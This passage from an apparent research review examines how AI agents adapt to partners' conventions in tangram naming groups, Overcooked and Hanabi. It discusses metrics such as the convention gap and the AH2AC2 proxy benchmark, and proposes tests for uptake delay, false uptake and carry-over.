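Agents that followed their partners left more of the ideas to people, and agreement didn't fall significantly. The ratio would also fall if the agents' influence on vocabulary grew, so it doesn't measure only their influence on ideas. Following partners also didn't solve the group's main problem, since agreement apparently stayed well below the all-human group's. An agent that copies each partner in turn may carry one person's wording to the next person, who uses different wording. Adapting well to individual partners is therefore not enough to give a group a common language.

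#### How far to trust the group results

There were only enough participants for one group in each condition. The significance tests compare the members of these groups, but members influence one another, and two all-human groups might also differ by 8% or more. The improvement with three agents could therefore easily be chance. The 23% drop is harder to dismiss, but it also comes from a single group.

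The model matters as well as the number of agents. When Chen and colleagues used a smaller Qwen model for the eight agents, agreement was 0.725, slightly above the all-human group. They suggest the smaller model changed its wording too much to pull people towards it. A group made up of one-third agents is therefore not a general danger point, and groups with other models might behave quite differently.

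Questionnaire answers add some support to the idea that strong agreement can hide dissatisfaction. People endorsed the final description less in the group with 18 agents than in the group with three. In groups where agents made up no more than half the members, people were less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. In the group with 18 agents they were more willing, but that group had only six people to answer.

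Chen and colleagues argue that the agents' geometric descriptions would also be harder for new members to adopt. They didn't test this. The score rewarded similar sentences, so nobody had to pick the figure from others, and no newcomer tried to use a group's description. A list of triangles and squares is probably slower to use than "the sitting rabbit", but it might be clearer to a stranger who doesn't see the rabbit.

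### Using both names

An AI can sometimes meet both its partner's needs and other people's. If a nurse nicknames an infusion pump "Gerald", the AI can use that name with the nurse and write "infusion pump 14" in the ward's records.

People already adjust their words to their audience in roughly this way, as Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's directors did. But the directors switched from one partner to another, whereas the AI would have to use both names on the same day and remember who knows which. None of the experiments above tests whether an AI can do this reliably, or whether it saves a team time.

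Suppose calling the pump "Gerald" saves the pair 2 seconds on each of 40 uses, or 80 seconds in total. The pump appears in four records, and two colleagues read each one. Each colleague loses 15 seconds per record working out what "Gerald" refers to, or 120 seconds in total. Translating the name takes 3 seconds per record, mostly because the nurse checks it, or 12 seconds in total.

| Choice | Saved by the pair | Lost on records | Net saving |
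|---|---|---|---|
| Standard name everywhere | 0 seconds | 0 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Private name everywhere | 80 seconds | 120 seconds | −40 seconds |
| Private name in conversation, standard name in records | 80 seconds | 12 seconds | 68 seconds |

Using both names is best here, but the table assumes that the AI always translates correctly. If each wrong entry sends somebody to the wrong pump and wastes 10 minutes, an error rate above about 3% cancels out the time saved. If a mistake could hurt a patient, the pair should probably use the standard name in conversation too. If nobody else will read the records, translating them only wastes time.

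If the AI has misunderstood which pump is Gerald, the private name hides the error from everyone who could have noticed it. An explicit list of agreed names, like the one Bingham proposed for tangrams, would let the nurse check. Someone may also write the private name in a record out of habit. And the nurse might read "pump 14" and think the AI means a different pump, just as Metzing and Brennan's listeners hesitated when a familiar partner changed an agreed name.

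Writing both names the first time, as in "infusion pump 14 (Gerald)", would avoid most of this confusion and add only a word. Some indirect evidence suggests it would help outsiders too. *Audience Design through Social Interaction during Group Discussion* describes experiments by Jean Fox Tree in which overhearers understood descriptions of abstract shapes better from a dialogue than from a monologue, because the dialogue described the shapes from more than one perspective. A second name can likewise give a reader another clue, though "Gerald" would help only someone who has heard it before.

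Private and standard names are harder to combine when outsiders hear the conversation itself. Air traffic controllers can't use a private word with one pilot and a standard one with the rest, because all the pilots are listening to the same frequency. An AI in a group chat or an operating theatre should likewise use the standard name unless everyone present knows the private one.

Some things have no standard name, such as a tangram figure or a step that a pair has just invented for assembling a machine. In these cases, the AI can record a fuller description along with the short name, preferably with a picture, because newcomers in Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's study gained nothing from hearing the names of figures they couldn't see.

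## How can this adaptivity be tested?

A final score can't show whether an agent adapted to its partner. The pair may score well because the agent adopted the person's convention, because the task didn't require one, or because the person gave up and worked around the agent.

Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Helping Whom?*, tested for this adaptivity in Overcooked by counting useful handovers. If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up and cooks it, that counts as one. It doesn't count if the onion goes back to the first player or never ends up in a soup. The researchers paired 31 students with four agents, including one trained by Fictitious Co-Play.

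In a kitchen where neither player could make soup alone, the correlation between a pair's score and its number of useful handovers was 0.81. It was only 0.19 in the ring-shaped kitchen, where one player could do everything. The best agent in that kitchen, COLE, averaged 76 points with fewer than two useful handovers.

When people in the ring-shaped kitchen put down something an agent could have used, the agents ignored it 70–98% of the time. People may have put some of these items down by mistake or for their own use, so ignoring them wasn't necessarily a failure.

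The researchers also used a scripted partner that only put onions on the counter for the agent to cook. Two of the agents never scored a point with this partner, but they averaged 41 and 23 points with people in the same kitchen. People could cook the onions themselves when the agent didn't, which probably hid much of the agents' failure.

### The convention gap

In Hanabi, researchers can estimate how much players gain from hints beyond their literal content. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026), in *The Convention Gap*, calculate the chance that each played card will fail, using only what the hints literally mean and the cards the player can see. They average this over many plays and subtract the actual failure rate:

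gap = (1/N) Σ pᵢ − (1/N) Σ yᵢ

Here pᵢ is the calculated chance that play *i* fails, yᵢ is 1 if it fails and 0 if it doesn't, and N is the number of plays.

In one example, a player knows from hints that a card is red or blue and isn't a 1. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack 3, so only a red 2 or a blue 4 would fit. After the player rules out the cards they can see, eight possible cards remain: one each of the red 2, 3, 4 and 5, one blue 2, two blue 4s and one blue 5. Three of the eight would fit, so playing the card has a 5/8 (62.5%) chance of failing.

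Suppose the player plays this card and four others, whose chances of failure are 50%, 37.5%, 25% and 0%. The average chance of failure across the five plays is 35%. If only one fails, the actual rate is 20% and the gap is 15 percentage points. Luck could easily produce a gap this large over five plays, so the researchers use thousands of plays.

If the partner's choice of hints carries no extra information, the gap should average zero. Fukushima and colleagues checked this with about 2 million simulated plays and found an average gap of −0.01 points.

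*What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) used the gap to compare people with the five levels of off-belief agents. The human data came from 425 two-player games on hanab.live.

| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | 26.2 |
| Level 1 agent | 7.8% | 6.3% | 1.6 |
| Level 2 agent | 15.4% | 3.0% | 12.4 |
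| Level 5 agent | 24.1% | 2.4% | 21.7 |

In common situations, the gap was similar for people and the level 5 agent. When players immediately played a card that a colour hint had just pointed to, the gap was 41 points for people and 40 for the agent. But when the colour hint had pointed to a different card, the gap was 61 points for people and only 14 for the agent.

In most of these plays, people played cards that no hint had pointed to. Based on literal information alone, about 70% of them should have failed, but fewer than 6% did. Fukushima and Puphal think the players were using finesses, like the one that got Ben to play his red 2.

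However, these people had learned their conventions before they met. The hanab.live community publishes and teaches the H-Group system, which includes the finesse. Pairs who appeared together in only one game already had a gap of 23.6 points, compared with 26.6 for pairs with five or more. The 61 points therefore measure how well people use a taught convention, not how quickly they invent one.

A researcher could look for an improvised convention by comparing a pair's gap before and after one partner introduces it, but this would take many games. Fukushima and Puphal calculate that estimating an agent's gap to within 5 points takes 52 to 139 plays of one kind. People played a card after an indirect colour hint about once every two games, so at that rate a pair would need roughly 90 to 250 games.

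### What the gap leaves open

A positive gap doesn't prove that partners share a convention, because a partner who prefers to hint at playable cards also produces a positive gap. In one of Fukushima and colleagues' simulations, a program that just played whatever its partner hinted at had a gap of 15.5 points.

A gap of zero does not prove that the partner's hints carried no extra information, either. An agent that plays only cards it knows are safe will have a gap of zero whatever its partner does. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level 1 agent played with a level 5 agent, its gap was 0.1 points overall but −19.5 points on cards that no hint had pointed to.

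A larger gap isn't necessarily better, either. The level 5 agent averaged 24.2 points a game, while the people had a larger gap and averaged 18.5. The gap also doesn't measure how much the players depend on a convention. When Fukushima and Puphal stopped two level 5 agents from playing a card straight after a colour hint, the agents often played it a turn later, and their score fell by 2.0 points. When the researchers banned plays of cards known only by their colour, it fell by 5.8.

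The gap also depends on both partners. Fukushima and colleagues examined older games in which 228 people played with three AI programs. Two of the programs chose hints by first working out which action the person should take, and the third didn't. People took similar risks with all three, measured by the literal chance of failure, but the gap was 24 and 20 points with the first two and 6 with the third. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same people across programs.

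An agent that expects conventions can do badly with a partner who doesn't use them. When level 5 agents played with each other, about 1% of the cards they played straight after a colour hint failed. With a level 1 partner, 13% failed, because the level 5 agent inferred a message that the hints didn't contain. The mixed pair averaged 19.3 points, less than the 21.1 that two level 1 agents scored together.

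Fukushima and colleagues point out that one can't tell from the gap which partner adapted, and suggest swapping partners. Suppose a person and an agent have worked up to 9 points a round. The tester then pairs the person with a fresh copy of the agent, and the agent with a new person. If the original person's new pair still scores 9 but the original agent's drops to 4, the person had done most of the adapting. If the scores are reversed, the agent had. The tester should look mainly at the first few rounds after the swap, because the new partners will start learning too.

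### Using programs in place of people

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so Dizdarević and colleagues built the Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge (AH2AC2). In it, agents play Hanabi with human proxies, which are programs trained in two stages to imitate people.

First, a network learned to predict people's moves from 101,096 two-player games and 46,525 three-player games. When these imitations of human play were paired with copies of themselves, they lost all their lives and scored zero in 11–18% of two-player games and 66–76% of three-player games.

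The proxies then practised with copies of themselves, with a penalty for drifting away from the imitation. This second stage minimises

(1 − λ) × L + λ × D(imitation, proxy).

L is the usual training loss, which pushes the proxy towards higher scores. D measures how much the proxy's move probabilities differ from the imitation's, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between the two. Without the penalty, the proxies could develop private conventions, like other self-play agents. After this stage, they scored zero in fewer than 0.4% of games. The two-player proxies' first choice still matched the human move in 63% of positions.

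Entrants can't download the proxies. They receive 3,079 human games to learn from, register their experiment in advance and get a single run of 1,000 games. This makes it hard to tune an agent to the proxies. It also favours methods that need little human data. The initial two-player results were:

| Agent playing with the proxies | Average score |
|---|---|
| Other human proxies, for comparison | 22.8 |
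| Off-belief agent, level 4 | 21.0 |
| Agent trained to partner an imitation of the released games | 19.4 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 14.0 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 |
| Self-play agent | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1, given a description of the H-Group conventions | 9.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1, without the description | 5.4 |
| Imitation of the released games | 2.1 |

The off-belief agent came within 2 points of the proxies without seeing any human games. It had developed some of the same conventions in training, such as treating a colour hint as a signal to play. A high score in AH2AC2 therefore doesn't mean an agent learned anything from its partner.

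DeepSeek-R1, a language model from early 2025, did better in the two-player game when it read the conventions. In the three-player game, it scored about 14.5 on average whether or not it read them, slightly more than any other entrant. It played only 100 games in each test, and newer models may do much better.

The proxies use the history of the current game, so they can respond to an unexpected move. But they don't learn from one game to the next, and nothing in their training leads them to introduce a new convention. AH2AC2 is therefore a good test of whether an agent fits in with players who use H-Group conventions, but a poor one of whether it can pick up an improvised convention. Dizdarević and colleagues also leave it to future work to compare the proxies with real people in live games.

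### What imitations of people miss

Fukushima and Puphal trained their own imitation model on 1,700 of the released two-player games, without the second stage. It learned the most common convention. When it played its newest card right after a colour hint about that card, its gap was 60 points, about the same as the level 5 agent's. But after colour hints about a different card, its gap was −6 points, compared with 61 for people. When it played its newest card without any hint about it, 95.5% of the plays failed and its gap was −32 points, compared with 49 for people.

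An imitation of the level 5 agent, trained in the same way on a similar number of games, kept most of the original's pattern of gaps. Fukushima and Puphal conclude that imitation preserves frequent conventions and loses rare ones. Plays of the newest card without a hint make up only about 1% of the human games.

However, the experiment has a weakness, because part of the apparent loss may come from a mismatch between partners. Two copies of the human imitation lost every game they played together, so the researchers paired the imitation with a level 5 agent, which rarely uses indirect hints. Even a perfect copy of a human player would have misread some of this agent's hints as finesses. The imitation of the level 5 agent did better on unhinted cards with the same partner, but it had never learned to expect a finesse.

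Fukushima and Puphal didn't test the AH2AC2 proxies, which learned from about 60 times as many two-player games as their models did and then practised. Fukushima and Puphal's imitations of the level 5 agent became more accurate with more data, so the AH2AC2 proxies may well have kept more of people's rare conventions.

More data would help less with improvised conventions. A signal that two friends invented one evening might appear in five games out of 100,000, so a model trained to imitate the average player would learn almost nothing from it. A test of adaptivity should therefore introduce new conventions deliberately.

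### A proposed test

A fuller test could combine methods that researchers have so far used separately. This proposal would probably change after a trial run.

The agent and its partner start with a convention they both know. At a round the tester has chosen, the partner starts using a new one without announcing it. The tester varies four things:

| What varies | Versions | Mistakes this can reveal |
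|---|---|---|
| Value of the new convention | worse than, equal to or better than the old one | settling for a poor convention, or resisting a good one |
| Partner's adaptability | never switches back, switches back after a few rounds, switches back when asked | giving up too early, or insisting for too long |
| Reason for the odd move | new convention, single slip, personal habit | taking a slip or habit for a convention |
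| Who is present | same partner, new partner, third person who joins | using a private convention with someone who doesn't know it |

Starting from one basic case and changing one factor at a time takes nine versions. Testing every combination would take 81, and some of those would make no sense because a slip has no value as a convention.

Parts of this design already exist. *CooT* (2025) describes an Overcooked experiment in which the partner changes how it plays partway through. Sriraman and colleagues ran a version of their matching game in which the partner adapts for a fixed number of steps and then repeats its last action. *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) allows for partners who change strategy during a game in response to the agent's actions. Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark's experiments with newcomers provide a model for the last row of the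 table.

The tester then needs four measures.

**Delay in uptake** is the number of rounds between the partner's first use of the convention and the start of the agent's first run of three correct responses. Only rounds in which the convention makes a difference should count. *CooT* similarly counts the episodes until the pair scores as well as it would have if the partner had played the new way from the start.

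**False uptake** is the share of a partner's slips and habits that the agent treats as new conventions. If the agent asks what the partner meant, the tester should record the question separately, along with the time or effort it took, because asking once may be the best response.

**Carry-over** is how often the agent uses one partner's convention with somebody who has never seen it. The tester should subtract how often a fresh copy of the agent uses the same convention, since anyone might call a tangram "the ice skater". Two people can also choose the same name independently, so a study of shared names should compare real pairs with artificial pairs of people who never played together.

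**Points lost** is the best total that any strategy could earn with this partner, minus what the agent earned.

*Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) uses a related measure for games in which other players suddenly change their behaviour. The measure compares the agent's score over the 100 rounds after a change with what it would have earned by choosing the best response each round. One agent lost the fewest points by this measure, but a different one best predicted the other players' moves. So a tester should measure prediction and performance separately.

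But if the partner can switch conventions, the agent's score should be compared with the best total over the whole game, not with the best response in each round. In the 6-and-10 game, when the partner is using the 6-point convention, the best response for that round is to match it. An agent that always followed would therefore appear to lose no points, even if two or three rounds of steering the partner would have raised every later score to 10.

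### Scoring agents over 20 rounds

Suppose two agents each play 20 rounds of the 6-and-10 game with two kinds of partner. The first agent always follows its partner. The second uses the standard convention for the first three rounds, then follows its partner if the partner hasn't switched. One kind of partner never leaves their own 6-point convention, while the other kind switches to the standard convention after seeing it for three rounds.

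| | Partner never switches | Partner switches after three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Agent that always follows | 120 | 120 |
| Agent that probes for three rounds | 102 | 170 |
| Best reachable total | 120 | 170 |
| Lost by always following | 0 | 50 |
| Lost by probing | 18 | 0 |

With the fixed partner, the probing agent gives up 6 points in each of three rounds. With the adaptable partner, it also earns nothing for three rounds but then gets 10 points in each of the other 17. The agent that always follows never shows this partner the standard convention, so the pair stays at 6 points per round.

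No agent can avoid losses with both kinds of partner unless it knows in advance which kind it has. The probing agent has the higher average if more than about 26% of partners switch. A benchmark that reports only an average could therefore rank either agent first, depending on its mix of partners. It should report the losses for each kind of partner.

An agent that always used the standard convention would also score 170 with the adaptable partner, but it would score 0 with the fixed one. It would get full marks on a test that used only adaptable partners, because the partners would do all the adapting.

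Tests should also vary when partners switch. If a partner needs four rounds, the probing agent gives up one round too soon and scores 102 out of a possible 160. That loses 58 points, compared with 40 for always following. If every adaptable partner in a test switched after three rounds, developers could build agents that probe for exactly three.

The same game can show the trade-off between adopting a new convention late and mistaking a one-off move for one. Suppose the pair has been using the standard convention, and in round 5 the partner uses a different one worth 6 points. One agent copies its partner's last move. A more cautious agent waits for two unusual moves in a row before switching.

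| Reason for the odd move | Quick agent's total | Cautious agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| A single slip | 180 | 190 |
| A new convention that the partner keeps using | 130 | 124 |

The quick agent loses 10 points more after a slip and 6 fewer after a real change, so it does better on average only if more than 62.5% of these cases are real changes. The same threshold applies to matching the partner in a single round. A test with few slips will therefore favour quick agents, so the tester should choose a slip rate that is realistic for the job.

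### Scripted partners that can talk

A scripted partner gives every agent the same test, and the tester knows whether an odd move was a slip. In a conversation, however, the script has to respond to what the agent says.

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) solved this with branching scripts. Its benchmark contains 240 tasks for small teams, in which one teammate can say only lines written in advance. Language models label each message from the agent, for example as agreeing or objecting, and the label determines the scripted teammate's next line. When two people labelled a sample of 40 messages, they agreed with the models on 33.

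Wu and colleagues test agents on three versions of each task. The agent first works alone with all the facts, then in a team where the scripted teammate behaves well, and finally in a team where that teammate causes a problem. They score an agent only on tasks it can solve alone, so that a lack of basic ability isn't mistaken for poor teamwork.

A test of this adaptivity could have three versions. In the first, the agent would receive a written list of the partner's signals. In the second, the partner would use a convention the agent already knows. In the third, the partner would introduce a new convention without explaining it. If an agent fails even with the list, the tester can't blame its failure in the third version on poor adaptivity.

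The benchmark covers eight aspects of teamwork, including sharing information, taking initiative and handling conflict. It doesn't cover forming conventions, but some of its results suggest things to test.

In the conflict tasks, models had to agree with a teammate on how to divide resources, aiming for the highest combined value. Working alone, five leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, found the best split every time. When a teammate pushed for a worse split and threatened to leave, they accepted it in 81% of runs. A model might also abandon a better convention as soon as its partner objects, so a test should include partners who object at first but would switch after hearing a good reason. The agreements still reached 95% of the best combined value on average, so giving way usually sacrificed little value. If giving way on a convention also does little harm, an agent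 shouldn't lose many marks for it.

In the initiative tasks, something needed doing that nobody had asked the model to do. Three models acted in 92% of runs when they had little other work, but in only 72% when they had a lot. When they failed to act, it was almost always because they hadn't noticed the need. People also introduce conventions while an agent is busy, so a test should include rounds in which the agent has other work to do. Afterwards, the tester could ask the agent what the partner's signal meant. If it answers correctly but never responded to the signal, it noticed the convention but failed to use it.

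### Testing with real people

Simulated partners can give a misleading ranking. Biswas, Palod and colleagues tested their four Overcooked agents with programs trained to imitate people as well as with real people. These are the average scores in the ring-shaped kitchen:

| Agent | With simulated people | With real people |
|---|---|---|
| HSP | 160 | 41 |
| MEP | 140 | 50 |
| COLE | 100 | 76 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 100 | 23 |

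HSP did best with the simulated people and second worst with the real ones. Nearly two thirds of the participants had never played Overcooked, which may explain why scores were lower overall. Inexperience doesn't explain the change in ranking as easily, although with 31 people some of that change could be chance.

Real people get annoyed, give up on a convention or explain it in words, while a scripted partner does so only if somebody has thought to include it. But when a real person makes an odd move, the tester often can't tell whether it was a slip. One solution is to have a member of the research team play the partner, as Metzing and Brennan did. The tester could teach the partner a convention in private and tell them when to start using it, but let them react naturally to whatever the agent does.

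A person following such instructions would probably use the convention more consistently than someone who had just made it up. The tester should therefore also let some pairs play long enough to invent their own conventions, then ask each person privately what signals they were using and when they started.

Measuring false uptake this way would take many people. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing an agent that misreads 10% of slips from one that misreads 20%, a tester needs about 200 slips per agent. If each person can make only two convincing slips in a session, the test needs at least 100 people per agent. Scripts are therefore more practical for comparing many agents on this measure. Human participants are more useful for finding out how long partners keep trying a convention that the agent hasn't picked up.
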